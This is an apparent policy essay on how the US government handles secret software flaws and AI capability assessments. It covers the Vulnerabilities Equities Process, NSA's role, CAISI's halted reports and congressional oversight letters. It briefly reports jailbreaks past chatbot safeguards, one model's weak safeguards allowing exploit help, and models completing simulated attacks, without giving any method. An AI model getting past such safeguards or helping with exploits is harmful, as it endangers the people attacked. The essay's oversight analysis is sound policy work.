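The best-known example of the danger of secrecy is EternalBlue, a tool that NSA used to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool, according to International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Two months later, attackers used the stolen tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals across England. NSA's secrecy had left Windows users exposed for years, although the hospitals could have avoided the attack by installing the patch.

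### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws. The White House published the unclassified rules in November 2017 as *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. The rules make disclosure the normal outcome and allow secrecy only for "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using a flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

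A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. NSA runs the secretariat that handles the paperwork.
2. Other agencies can claim a stake. They then have five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*.
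3. An Equities Review Board ratifies the agencies' agreement or votes. It has members from ten agencies, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, State, Justice and Treasury, and meets monthly, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the flaw every year.

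The board considers how much harm attackers could do with the flaw, how useful the flaw would be to the government, and the effect on relations with companies and other countries. It can choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or informing allies at a classified level.

An ordinary case would take about 46 days if agencies used all five days and then waited a month for a meeting, and the government took seven business days to contact the maker. That is longer than the 30 days of early access that developers can give the government under the June 2026 order. The government moves faster if attackers are already using the flaw.

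Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, said the government had to guard the software flaws it kept secret "as carefully as our military services protect the traditional weapons" (SiliconANGLE, 2017). Six months earlier, the WannaCry attack had spread using an exploit leaked from the NSA, which gave reason to doubt that the government could do this.

The rules are public, but the government publishes little about the results. Its first public count covered 2023, when it disclosed 39 flaws. It had considered ten of them in earlier years and presumably kept them secret until then. It did not say how many flaws it was still keeping secret, so the 39 could be nearly all of the flaws it had or a small fraction.

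### Whether the process covers AI findings

The process covers some of what an AI model discovers. If NSA's analysts use Mythos to find an unknown flaw in a web browser, they should submit the flaw just as they would if a person had found it. But nobody has to submit the discovery that Mythos is good at finding such flaws, because that discovery is not a flaw in an information system. The process also doesn't apply to a finding that a model can help someone grow a virus. It is less clear whether the process covers jailbreaks, because a way past a chatbot's safeguards is arguably a vulnerability in an information system.

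AI could also find more flaws than a board that meets once a month can review. If NSA's models found 500 flaws a month (an invented figure), the agencies would have to take a position on about 25 every working day.

There is no public equivalent for capability findings of the process for software flaws, in which NSA runs the secretariat but has to persuade other agencies. Under the June order, NSA's director decides which models the testing framework covers. The director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter to two White House officials.

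| | Software flaws (2017 rules) | Assessments of AI models (June 2026 order) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on sharing | A board from ten agencies | NSA's director |
| Normal outcome | The government tells the maker | The government shares results "as appropriate" |
| Review of what stays secret | Every year | None announced |
| Detailed rules | Published, except for classified parts | Unpublished |

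The order's arrangement is quicker, and the unpublished framework may contain safeguards. But no other agency is publicly known to have a right to object if NSA misjudges a model or wants to keep a finding to itself.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research centres assess models first, which would partly help. It notes that the centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. But they do depend on government sponsors, and the centres it names already work with the agencies that run the tests. They would be well placed to catch a technical mistake but less able to resist NSA over whether to keep a finding secret.

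The government could extend the equities process to capability findings, with some changes. Telling the maker of a flawed program is useful because it can write a patch, but a developer that reports a finding already knows about it. The board would have to decide which defenders to warn and how much to tell them. It could use the options between disclosure and secrecy, for example by asking DNA companies to tighten a particular check without naming the model that had learned to defeat it. The Department of Health and Human Services, which is not one of the ten agencies, would need a seat on the board.

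### What the public can learn from a secret test

NNSA has little reason to keep a finding for its own use, since the United States has known how to build nuclear weapons for 80 years. It keeps secrets because the Atomic Energy Act requires it to. If Claude's answers to its questions contained Restricted Data, NNSA could not publish them, and the public would learn only that a test took place.

Outsiders then can't judge how good the test was. A researcher couldn't point out that NNSA had asked too few questions or failed to get past the model's refusals. Other developers wouldn't learn whether some kinds of training data make the danger worse. Members of Congress deciding whether to fund more testing would have to rely on the agency's word, although those on the relevant committees can usually get a classified briefing.

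An agency can disclose part of a finding without revealing the secret itself. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model, with the strongest American models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the American models took full control of the target program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. The assessment gives these American scores only as averages, without naming the models.

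Reporting averages doesn't always hide which model was tested. The same report mentions that one American or other closed model finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute had already published that score for Mythos Preview, so anyone comparing the two documents could probably guess which model it was.

Each year, NNSA could publish the number of models it tested, whether it tested them without safeguards, and how many gave help beyond public sources. If it did this whatever the results, its silence about one model would reveal nothing. The totals would need to cover several developers, because a count based on one company's models would identify the company.

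The agency could also wait to publish until a model is no longer available. Anthropic has retired both models that NNSA is known to have tested, so publishing a finding of dangerous capabilities would no longer show a would-be weapon-maker which model to use. People might infer that newer Claude models could do at least as much, but publishing would help settle whether Heidy Khlaaf was right that Claude had nothing worth filtering.

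### The halt in CAISI's public reports

In early June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the new order on AI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, attributed this to people familiar with the matter. CAISI continued to test models internally. The White House had also made it remove a May announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

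The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but the halt was only partial. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the June instruction (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). The only assessments of particular American models on the list are the two joint tests with Britain from late 2024. CAISI was therefore publishing little about American models even before the halt, though officials may have stopped reports that it was about to release.

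Security is a reasonable argument for withholding such reports. If an agency says publicly that a model is good at hacking, criminals learn which one to try, and a report on weak safeguards is most dangerous before the developer fixes them. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in testing.

But that argument does not explain why the reports on Chinese models continued. CAISI (2026) publicly reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits and block fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards do. Since anyone can download GLM-5.2, this information is at least as useful to an attacker as the same information about an American chatbot. The administration may have wanted to protect American companies' confidential information or reputations, or to discourage people from using Chinese models.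 In its statement to the Journal, the White House praised Cairncross but gave no reason for the halt.

Some of the opposition came from the President's own party. Budd supported a larger role for NSA but asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open results help outside researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had warned businesses about security problems. OpenAI had also talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power, though it has a reason to prefer a tester that cannot block a release.

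### Questions from Congress

In another letter, dated 3 August, five Democrats asked six senior officials to explain the roles of CAISI, NSA and CISA (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the tests and how a company could use its own technical evidence to challenge a decision.

Their main example was the June export control on Anthropic's models. The government cited a national security concern that it did not disclose, and later accounts described it as a narrow jailbreak. The finding may have justified the control, but customers who lost access had no way to judge whether it did. The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable vulnerability from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

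Ten days later, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask for the "specific justifications" for blocking CAISI's reports (Khanna, 2026). He also objected that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship, although the White House's 2025 plan had told it to study these and publish the results "as appropriate". He asked for answers by 1 September. The administration does not appear to have published a reply to any of these letters.

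Outside groups have also struggled to get information. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of tests under the June order or disclose that a company took part, CBS News reported. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents on the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the National Cyber Director's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

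### White House control of the testing centre

The October plan would put three of the centre's senior officials under Kratsios and Cairncross. Cairncross had told the centre to stop publishing. Both already had some influence over it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited them to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, according to a Reuters report on CNA that cited The Information. The White House removed the centre's new director around the same time. The evidence for the October plan comes from unnamed officials, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

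The centre was never very independent, since Lutnick, a member of the President's cabinet, could already overrule it. Besides making the centre harder to ignore, the move might stop two agencies from giving a developer contradictory advice.

The argument against the move is that people who test a model should not answer to people with a political interest in the result. If the centre found a serious danger in a model from a company the President had just praised, a supervisor could delay the finding until after the launch without changing it, and nobody outside would know. The arrangement described in November, under which staff report informally to a White House office, makes such a delay harder to detect because there may be no written order for Congress to ask about.

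Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He thought this pushed aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and he wanted officials to explain their decisions publicly. The same article compares AI testing with government crash tests, whose results are public. The comparison works for many of the risks Toh mentions, but less well for weapons, because publishing a weapons finding could help someone cause harm in a way that publishing a crash rating does not.

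### What records would help

Much of this argument is about what agencies might do, because the public has little evidence of what they have done. A yearly record for each agency could show how many findings it received, how many it passed to defenders and how quickly, how many it kept secret, and how many of those it later disclosed.

When an agency discloses its findings matters as much as what share it discloses. In 2015 NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the software flaws that went through its internal review. The figure did not show whether NSA had used the flaws before disclosing them. An agency that exploited every flaw for two years and then told the software makers could report a disclosure rate of 100%.

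The most useful evidence about NSA would be what it has done with the flaws that Mythos has found for it since April 2026. If it sent nearly all of them to the equities board within days and the board disclosed most of them, developers would have much less reason to fear reporting to NSA. If it kept many flaws secret in software that American hospitals use, the case for reporting to a purely defensive agency would be stronger. An auditor with security clearances could check this and publish only the totals.

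White House influence on CAISI calls for a different check. The centre could keep each draft report and a log of every change requested by someone outside the testing team, and let the Commerce Department's inspector general read both. Its results could also be compared with those of Britain's institute. If both institutes tested the same American models and the American reports were consistently milder, someone should find out why. The cause might be political pressure, but it could also be the British institute's larger budget.
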